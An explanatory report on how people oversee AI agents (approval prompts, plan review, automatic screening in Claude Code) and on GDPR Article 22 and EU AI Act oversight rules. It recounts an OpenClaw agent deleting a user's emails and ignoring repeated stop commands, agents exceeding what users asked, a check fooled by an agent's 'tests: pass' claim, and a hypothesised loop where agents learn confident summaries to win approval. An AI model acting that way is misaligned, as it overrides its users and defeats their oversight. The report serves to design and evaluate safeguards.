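
Unlike the payments clerk, who judges one familiar kind of action, someone who uses an AI agent to write software may have to judge file deletions, downloads, database changes and messages to colleagues, often shown as commands that take expertise to read. The most detailed figures on how people handle approval requests come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs programs on the user's computer.

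### Four ways to ask for permission

An agent can ask the user to approve each action before taking it, or it can present a plan and carry it all out once the user agrees. The user can also give a standing permission, for example by clicking "don't ask again" for one type of command. With automatic screening, a separate program checks the agent's actions and involves the user in only a few of them.

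| Method | What the user can judge | What the user cannot judge | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Whether this step looks harmful | What the steps add up to, or what a script will do when it runs | Approval |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the goal, method and limits are right | The exact commands, and whether the agent will keep to the plan | Approval of the plan, then abort |
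| Standing permission | Whether a type of action is usually safe | The particular actions it will later cover | Abort |
| Automatic screening | The few actions that reach the user | Harmful actions that the screening program lets through | Approval for those few, abort for the rest |

An approval prompt may not show what a command will do. If it shows "python tidy.py", the user has to open the file to find out what the script deletes. A standing permission for all Python commands lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write its own Python programs and run them.

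Having users approve a plan suits the way people already divide work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from the user leads to about ten actions on average. A plan lets users review the decisions they have opinions about, but they still have to check that the agent follows it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

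Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how automatic screening works:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do edits to files in the project folder, which the user can review and reverse.
2. A fast program gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. A slower check examines whatever the fast one flagged and releases the actions it finds harmless.
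4. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

The screening program receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the program to a bad decision. A person who reads the agent's reasons before approving a command does not have this protection. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

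### How often users approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of plans. Some users may reject a plan only because they want a different method, so not every rejection prevents harm, but people clearly do push back when the question is worth their attention.

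Many users also disable approval prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can control most of a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Without automatic screening, these users' agents would often act unchecked.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out which dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the same commands through the screening program.

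| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Program blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Program allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the program caught 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Like the pilots who accepted clearances they should have refused, the testers had full authority to refuse but rarely used it. They also added little to the program, catching only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

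The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own data may do better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes can be harder to spot.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

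In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic found that the screening program missed 17%. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In August 2026, Anthropic made screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

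### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, they rely less on approval and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

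Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each step to stepping in when necessary. The figures show this move from approval to abort authority, but they don't measure how well users supervise. New users can object by refusing an approval prompt, while users who have switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if nobody watched more closely.

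Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these users were probably directing the work rather than guarding against danger.

Speed also limits what an interruption can achieve. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. If the agent takes ten actions in that time, the user has four or five seconds to notice and stop each one. That is enough for an edit the user can undo, but not for an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through its API are irreversible, so an organisation could require approval for these and its staff would still have very few requests to review.

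### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal while judging a long stream of commands, explanations and results, and stops reading them closely after enough approval prompts. The user also does less of the underlying work and so loses the skill needed to recognise a mistake, as Bainbridge described among operators of industrial plants.

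They also warn that developers can create a feedback loop when they reward approval instead of correct, well-checked work. Suppose a tired user approves an agent's plan because its summary is short and confident. If the developer treats the approval as success and trains the next version on it, that version may produce even more confident summaries with even less to check, even if nobody intends this.

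The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but it has not been observed. The evidence is strongest for its first step. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell from 17% to 5% over a session, as one would expect if people tire of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting harm to people's skills largely on users' accounts of their own work and on studies of other tasks, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from overseeing an agent, and a decline within one session might disappear after a night's sleep.

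Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because a tired user may not read an explanation and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust.

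The remedies include making fewer and better requests for approval. An agent can finish a logical unit of work before showing its changes, so that the user can judge related actions together. Before important decisions, users can record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Organisations can plant errors as tests, rotate staff and make sure the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. The payments company, for instance, should not pay its clerk a bonus for each invoice cleared.

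### When approvals outrun the capacity to check

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) is less about tired users than about the volume of decisions. It compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number that a person can properly check in that time. For the careful payments clerk, G is 1,000 invoices a day and H is 600.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval becomes a ritual as G rises far above H. In software development, the reviewer sees a green tick, meant to show that the automatic tests have passed, and clicks "approve" without reading the code. The tick may mean little, as in one of their examples, where a program accepts the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report as proof that the tests ran. The log records the same approval whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

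They call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which an irreversible decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. This differs from a responsibility gap because the clerk could have stopped a forgery by refusing every invoice, but may not have had time to find out which one was forged.

Romanchuk and Bondar present no measurements, and their examples are schematic. They maintain that the conclusion follows from their assumptions, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the organisation puts speed before checking. If G exceeds H under approval authority, the direct result is only a backlog. A clerk who checks 600 invoices and leaves 400 still understands every payment that goes out. The vacuum appears when a manager insists on an empty queue, and that manager should be held responsible for that choice.

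They also argue that more automatic tests make the problem worse, because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. Anthropic's experiment suggests that automatic checks can still prevent far more harm than hurried people do. Both claims can be true, because screening can stop most dangerous commands even if nobody understands the ones that get through.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer organisations three options, each with a drawback. The payments company could limit the agent to 600 invoices a day. It could make the finance director responsible for the whole day's payments and their error rate, instead of pretending that the clerk has judged each one. Or it could let the software decide and accept the losses as its own.

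### The inbox that Summer Yue could not protect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described a failure of both approval and abort authority (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and communicating with it by phone. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

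This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to fit within the model's limits. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

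*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes an attempt to delete them. The reports rest on Yue's posts and screenshots. One command visible in them refers to moving emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some.

Only an instruction in the agent's working memory enforced the approval authority Yue thought she had. Once that instruction was gone, she had only abort authority, and her stop command was just another message to the same agent. She had to run to a computer to use the control that worked. A factory emergency stop, by contrast, must override every other function with a single action.

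A safer design would enforce both rules outside the agent. The email service could let the agent read but not delete emails until Yue had approved a list. The service would block unapproved deletions no matter what the agent had forgotten. A stop button on her phone could end the agent's process or cut off its access to the mailbox. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with.

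A compulsory pause after 20 deletions would also have contained the damage. The agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise was held in the same working memory as the original instruction and protects the user no better. The test on a small inbox gave false reassurance because the fault appeared only with the full-size inbox.

### Choosing by risk and reversibility

An organisation can base its rules on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

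| Type of action | Example | Rule | If the user does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, and affects only the user's own work | Edit a file that has saved earlier versions | Act without asking, with a log and an undo function | The agent continues |
| Minor by itself but harmful in large numbers | Delete old emails | Screen each action, limit the total and let the user review the batch | The agent pauses at the limit |
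| Irreversible or costly | Pay a new supplier or delete a customer database | Require approval of the exact action, enforced outside the agent | Nothing happens |
| Weakens the controls themselves | Change the agent's own permissions or switch off its log | Block it | Nothing happens |

Singapore's governance framework for AI agents also recommends human approval when an agent behaves unusually and wherever users have set their own limits. An organisation in the European Union may have further human oversight duties under the AI Act, although Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the act's approach ill-suited to agents in *Regulating AI Agents*.

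OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can shop for their users, treat every purchase as a costly action. They became available on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). The payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, started in November with American subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

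These rules give the user the facts needed to judge a purchase, and the token protects the card details even if the agent makes a mistake. A fingerprint shows who approved a purchase, but it doesn't show whether that person read the list. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. If the agent no longer asks about each purchase, the user will need a firm spending limit instead.

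*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should decide on permission each time the agent tries to use a tool, not once at the start. The system should check whose authority the agent is using, for which task, and where the idea for the action came from. If an invoice contains an instruction to change a supplier's account number, that instruction comes from whoever wrote the invoice, not from the clerk using the agent, and the agent's access to the payment system does not make it legitimate.

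Surapani and colleagues identify limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems. A daily spending limit is easy to enforce when one agent pays from one account. It is harder to enforce when the agent passes tasks to other agents that use different services, because each may stay within its own limit while their combined spending exceeds what the user intended.

Screening could make the clerk's approval at the payments company meaningful again. Suppose a program for invoices had the error rates that Anthropic measured in its earlier tests, missing 17% of harmful actions and wrongly flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. It would flag about eight of the day's ten wrong invoices and four of the 990 sound ones. The clerk would have almost 40 minutes for each of these 12, which is enough time to phone the supplier. Flagged payments should stay on hold unless the clerk releases them,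 since a clerk who approved them without checking would let through the wrong invoices that the program had caught.

About two wrong payments a day would still go out unseen. If the clerk checked a random sample of 50 unflagged invoices each day, he or she would find a wrong one only about once every 12 days, so planting errors is a faster way to measure what the program misses. If the program caught nearly all the planted errors, the company could raise the limit for payments without approval. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's model or gives it a new tool.

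## Checking human intervention against the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software alone makes about people, and may require a human to take part. Whether the article applies depends largely on what a human reviewer does before the decision takes effect.

The payments clerk mostly handles invoices from other companies, and Article 22 protects only individuals. But suppose the company also buys work from freelance translators, and its agent closes the accounts of those it flags for suspected billing fraud. A translator could lose much of their income, so the company has to check that the arrangement complies with Article 22.

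### When the article applies

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's reliability, health or finances.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

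Cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit both have legal effects. Rejecting an online credit application can have a similarly significant effect. An ordinary targeted advertisement usually has neither kind of effect.

Article 22 gives people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The company therefore cannot wait for a translator to complain. It may let software decide alone only in three cases:

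- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, published guidelines on these rules, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed them. Under the guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, and a company cannot use the contract exception if another effective method would intrude less on people's privacy. An employer with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. In the translators' case, a manager could probably look at each suspected fraud, so the company would struggle to show that closing accounts automatically was necessary.

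The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An organisation may base an automated decision on these data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must also have suitable safeguards.

### A human before the decision or after it

Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 only if a person takes a real part before the decision is made, because by the time of a later review software has already made it. Later review is one of the safeguards an organisation owes when it relies on the contract or consent exception. The person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

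| How the company handles a suspected fraud | Does software decide alone? | What Article 22 requires |
|---|---|---|
| A manager studies the invoices and the translator's reply, then decides | No | Nothing, though the rest of the GDPR still applies |
| A manager confirms every closure the agent proposes without looking further | Yes | An exception and safeguards |
| The agent closes the account after a day unless a manager objects, and nobody opens the case | Yes, by the same reasoning | An exception and safeguards |
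| The agent closes the account at once, and a manager reviews it if the translator complains | Yes | An exception; the review is one of the safeguards |

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurer whose software sets the terms of a customer's contract. The insurer can protect the customer's interests by running a telephone line where she can ask a human to reconsider them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and found that 12 explicitly include a right to human intervention.

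A telephone line protects only people who know about it and call. If a translator does nothing, the closure stands and no human looks at it. A translator who complains may still lose several weeks' income before the review ends. The company should therefore measure how long its reviews take and how many of the people affected ask for one.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

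This test covers both the right to stop an action and much of the ability to do so. A manager who may reject the agent's suggestion but sees only a fraud score has the authority but not the relevant data. A manager who sees every invoice but has 30 seconds for each case cannot consider them properly. If a junior employee spots the mistake but needs permission to reverse it, the person who gives permission has to review the case.

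A similar standard applies to a review after the decision. The reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. If the translator sends a client's email confirming the disputed hours, a reviewer who only reruns the same software has not carried out a human review.

### When a score is the decision

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that in the CJEU's first ruling on Article 22, a human at the end of the process was not enough to keep the earlier automated step outside the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights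 as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. Calculating it is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that the national law on scoring provided a valid exception.

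The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank usually could not because it lacked the information.

Suppose the payments company bought fraud scores from an outside firm and nearly always closed the accounts of translators who scored badly. By the same reasoning, the firm's score could itself count as the decision, even if a manager at the company signed each closure. It is less clear how far the judgment applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it, since the court was concerned about separate organisations. The guidelines' rule against token involvement still applies in that case.

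The SCHUFA judgment does not set a percentage above which reliance on a score becomes too strong, though a lender whose staff depart from the score in a third of cases is in a better position than one whose staff almost never do. An organisation also cannot assume that meeting the EU AI Act's separate oversight duties for high-risk AI is enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after SCHUFA, a decision can satisfy those duties and still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

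### The Uber and Ola drivers

In three linked rulings of April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what human reviewers had done. One ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said software had flagged the drivers and two members of its risk team had then made each decision. Internal rules required the team to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

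A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

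According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the risk team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team had spoken to temporarily blocked drivers before deciding whether to deactivate them permanently.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. BDK Advokati conclude that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before the decision. The guidelines do not make such an opportunity a condition of human involvement, but an interview is good evidence of that involvement because it can give the reviewer information that the software lacked.

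Across the three cases, the court also treated processes such as fraud scoring, ride allocation and pricing as automated decisions, although companies may not think of them that way. In the Ola case, drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated rides. A company that has a human check only the final deactivation may therefore have missed earlier steps that need their own exception.

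After losing the case, Uber incurred a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023 for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case behind this fine began with a complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains.

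The Dutch regulator found that Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings, without any human involvement. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies automating permanent deactivations and will appeal. Uber says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine also covers temporary suspensions, which matters to any company that suspends people first and reviews their cases later.

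### What the organisation must explain

People can challenge a decision effectively only if they know how the organisation reached it. For solely automated decisions, the GDPR gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the Amsterdam court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind a decision and their general weight. The companies could withhold some details as trade secrets, but not everything.

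In C-203/22, a 2025 judgment about an Austrian credit check, the CJEU explained in more detail what such an explanation must achieve. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the information must be complete and specific enough for the person to check whether the decision was accurate, and it must show how the method led to the result.

A message saying "our system detected irregular activity" would not meet this standard. The company could instead tell the translator that the agent had found two invoices for the same 12 hours of work, that this finding counted far more than any other factor, and that the account would have stayed open without it. The translator could then reply that the invoices were for two jobs done on different days.

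The Amsterdam court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš criticises the restriction because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human decides, and notes that the Austrian regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. The SCHUFA ruling has since reduced the problem when the human relies heavily on a score. A company that operates in several countries can avoid the uncertainty by giving the same explanation whether or not a manager took part in the decision.

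### Changes in Britain and proposals in the EU

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and a government minister can define what that means.

*Unequal Uncertainty* explains that British organisations may now make most such decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as they do not use sensitive data. They must still inform people of the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

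Critics say the law is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement. The right to an explanation of the software's logic now covers only decisions under these safeguards, so a company can avoid both the safeguards and the explanation by claiming that its human involvement is meaningful. A British company therefore still needs evidence of what its reviewers do.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would help the payments company with its translators, but EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the original article as still in force, so the company has to comply with it.

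### Evidence that reviewers change outcomes

Uber's written procedures did not persuade the Amsterdam court because Uber could not show what its staff had done in the drivers' cases. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with its main principles. The guidelines recommend using a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks of using people's data, to record how much humans take part in decisions and at what stage. The organisation also needs records from individual cases.

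| What the company has to show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have the authority to change the result | A rule that lets them reject a closure, and cases in which they did so without needing permission |
| They are competent | Training records and results on test cases with known answers |
| They consider the relevant data | A record of what the screen showed, which documents they opened and what they learned from the translator |
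| They have enough time | The number of cases per reviewer and the time spent on each |
| They influence the result | Reversals, with written reasons, and checks on whether the reviewers were right |

A count of reversals is not enough by itself. Suppose reviewers reject 5% of the closures the agent proposes. To interpret that figure, the company could ask an independent team to re-examine 200 past cases without seeing the agent's score or the reviewers' decisions. Suppose the team finds that the translator had done nothing wrong in 12 of them.

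| | Wrong proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | All proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 9 of 12 | 1 of 188 | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Careless reviewers | 1 of 12 | 9 of 188 | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Both groups change the same number of outcomes, but only the careful reviewers protect innocent translators.

Very accurate software makes such evidence harder to produce, because a careful reviewer may almost never find a reason to disagree, like the dairy operator who had good reason to follow every alert. The law does not specify how many reversals are enough, and reviewers should not reject sound proposals just to improve the figures. If the company cannot show that its reviewers have a real influence, it is safer to treat the decision as solely automated, identify an exception and provide all the safeguards. If no exception fits, the company has to give its reviewers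 a larger part in the decision or stop using the software to make the decision.

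## Checking override and stop powers against the EU AI Act

If a manager takes a real part in closing a translator's account, the decision can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU AI Act has no similar exemption for human involvement. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can count as high-risk whether or not a human takes part in its decisions.

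A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a product. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, in which AI may perform a safety function. The payment agent is probably not high-risk, because paying other companies' invoices appears on neither list. The agent that closes translators' accounts is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers decisions to end a working relationship.

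Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign suitable people to oversee them. Neither article applies before 2 December 2027, but a company buying or building such a system now should plan for both.

### The powers in Article 14

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table matches each item to a kind of authority and adds a question that the company could ask about its translators' agent. (In the act, "operator" means a company such as a provider or deployer. Here it still means the person who oversees the system.)

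| What the operator must be able to do | Kind of authority | What the company could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A condition for using all three | Do managers know which invoices the agent tends to misread? |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A condition for using all three | How many planted errors do managers catch? |
| Interpret the output correctly | A condition for using all three | Can managers explain what a high fraud score means? |
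| Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output | Approval | Does the account stay open if the manager ignores the agent's proposal? |
| Override the output | Approval or veto if the action is still to come, abort if it has begun | Does the manager's decision replace the agent's? |
| Reverse the output | None of the three, since the action is complete | Does reopening an account restore the translator's work? |
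| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Abort | Does one control halt every closure in progress? |

Nothing in this list requires a system to wait for approval before each action, and a stop button is useful only if the system can act without asking. The article also doesn't specify what should happen when an operator doesn't respond, so approval, veto and abort authority can all comply. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the act's definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy". It therefore covers both agents that ask for confirmation at every step and agents that never ask.

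However, the company can't simply pick the cheapest arrangement, because oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A power to reverse an output is weak protection when reversal comes too late, though a provider might argue that it is enough because the article lists the powers to disregard, override "or" reverse an output. For example, if a manager reopens a translator's account after three weeks, the translator has still lost three weeks of work.

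The right authority can therefore differ from one action to the next, as with other AI agents. A recruitment agent could schedule interviews without approval, but requiring approval is easier to justify before it rejects an applicant, because the applicant may never learn of a mistake.

The stop power also requires deciding what counts as a safe state, as it does for machines. Suppose the agent suspends a translator's payments and closes the account a day later. If a manager stops the agent in between, the account stays open but the translator goes unpaid. A better stop function would also lift every suspension that no manager had confirmed.

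### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) is the exception because it requires approval. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

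Suppose a stadium's software matches a visitor's face to that of a banned fan. Staff may not turn the visitor away because of the match until two trained people have each checked and confirmed it. If either refuses or doesn't respond, the match has no effect, so each has approval authority.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses 30% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair still misses 30%, and the second check adds nothing. Real pairs will probably miss between 9% and 30%, because a close resemblance between the two faces can fool both reviewers.

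The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This could exempt many of the systems whose mistakes do the most harm, but a police force cannot exempt itself without a basis in law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also limits police use of "post-remote" identification, which searches recorded material instead of live images. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

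Authorisation after the search has started works like abort authority. If the court refuses, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it, though officers may already have seen the name.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer arranges

The act divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. The provider must identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on the market. It can build them into the system where technically feasible, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

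The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It may organise its own staff and resources for oversight as it chooses. The table shows how the division might apply if the payments company bought its translators' agent from a software firm.

| Problem | Who should have prevented it |
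|---|---|
| The screen shows a fraud score but has no way to open the invoices | Provider |
| The instructions don't mention that the agent often misreads foreign dates | Provider |
| The stop control leaves translators' payments suspended | Provider |
| A manager needs the finance director's permission to reject a closure | Deployer |
| A manager has one minute for each case | Deployer |
| The instructions call for trained reviewers, and the company assigns a temporary worker without training | Deployer |

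The software firm and the company can share responsibility for a failure. If the firm designed its screen for 20 cases a day and the company sends each manager 400, the company has caused the overload. But if the firm knew that managers could not work faster, it should have stated the limit in its instructions.

A company can also be both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report warns that an organisation may take on a provider's duties if it creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as screening CVs or managing staff performance, or puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system. If the payments company built the translators' agent itself on a general-purpose AI model, it could not hold a supplier responsible for the missing invoices.

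Article 26 also gives the deployer a kind of abort authority over the whole system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The company should decide in advance who can order a suspension, because a manager who can reject single closures but cannot switch the agent off may have to watch the same error recur while waiting for a director to do it.

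Deployers must keep any automatic system logs under their control for at least six months. The logs can show when a manager opened a case and what happened next. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

### What applies in December 2026

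The oversight duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the digital omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states not having set up all the necessary authorities.

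| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Articles 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

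In December 2026, therefore, no company has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. The AI literacy duty does apply, though the omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The GDPR applies in full, so the payments company can't wait until 2027 to give its managers a real say over closures.

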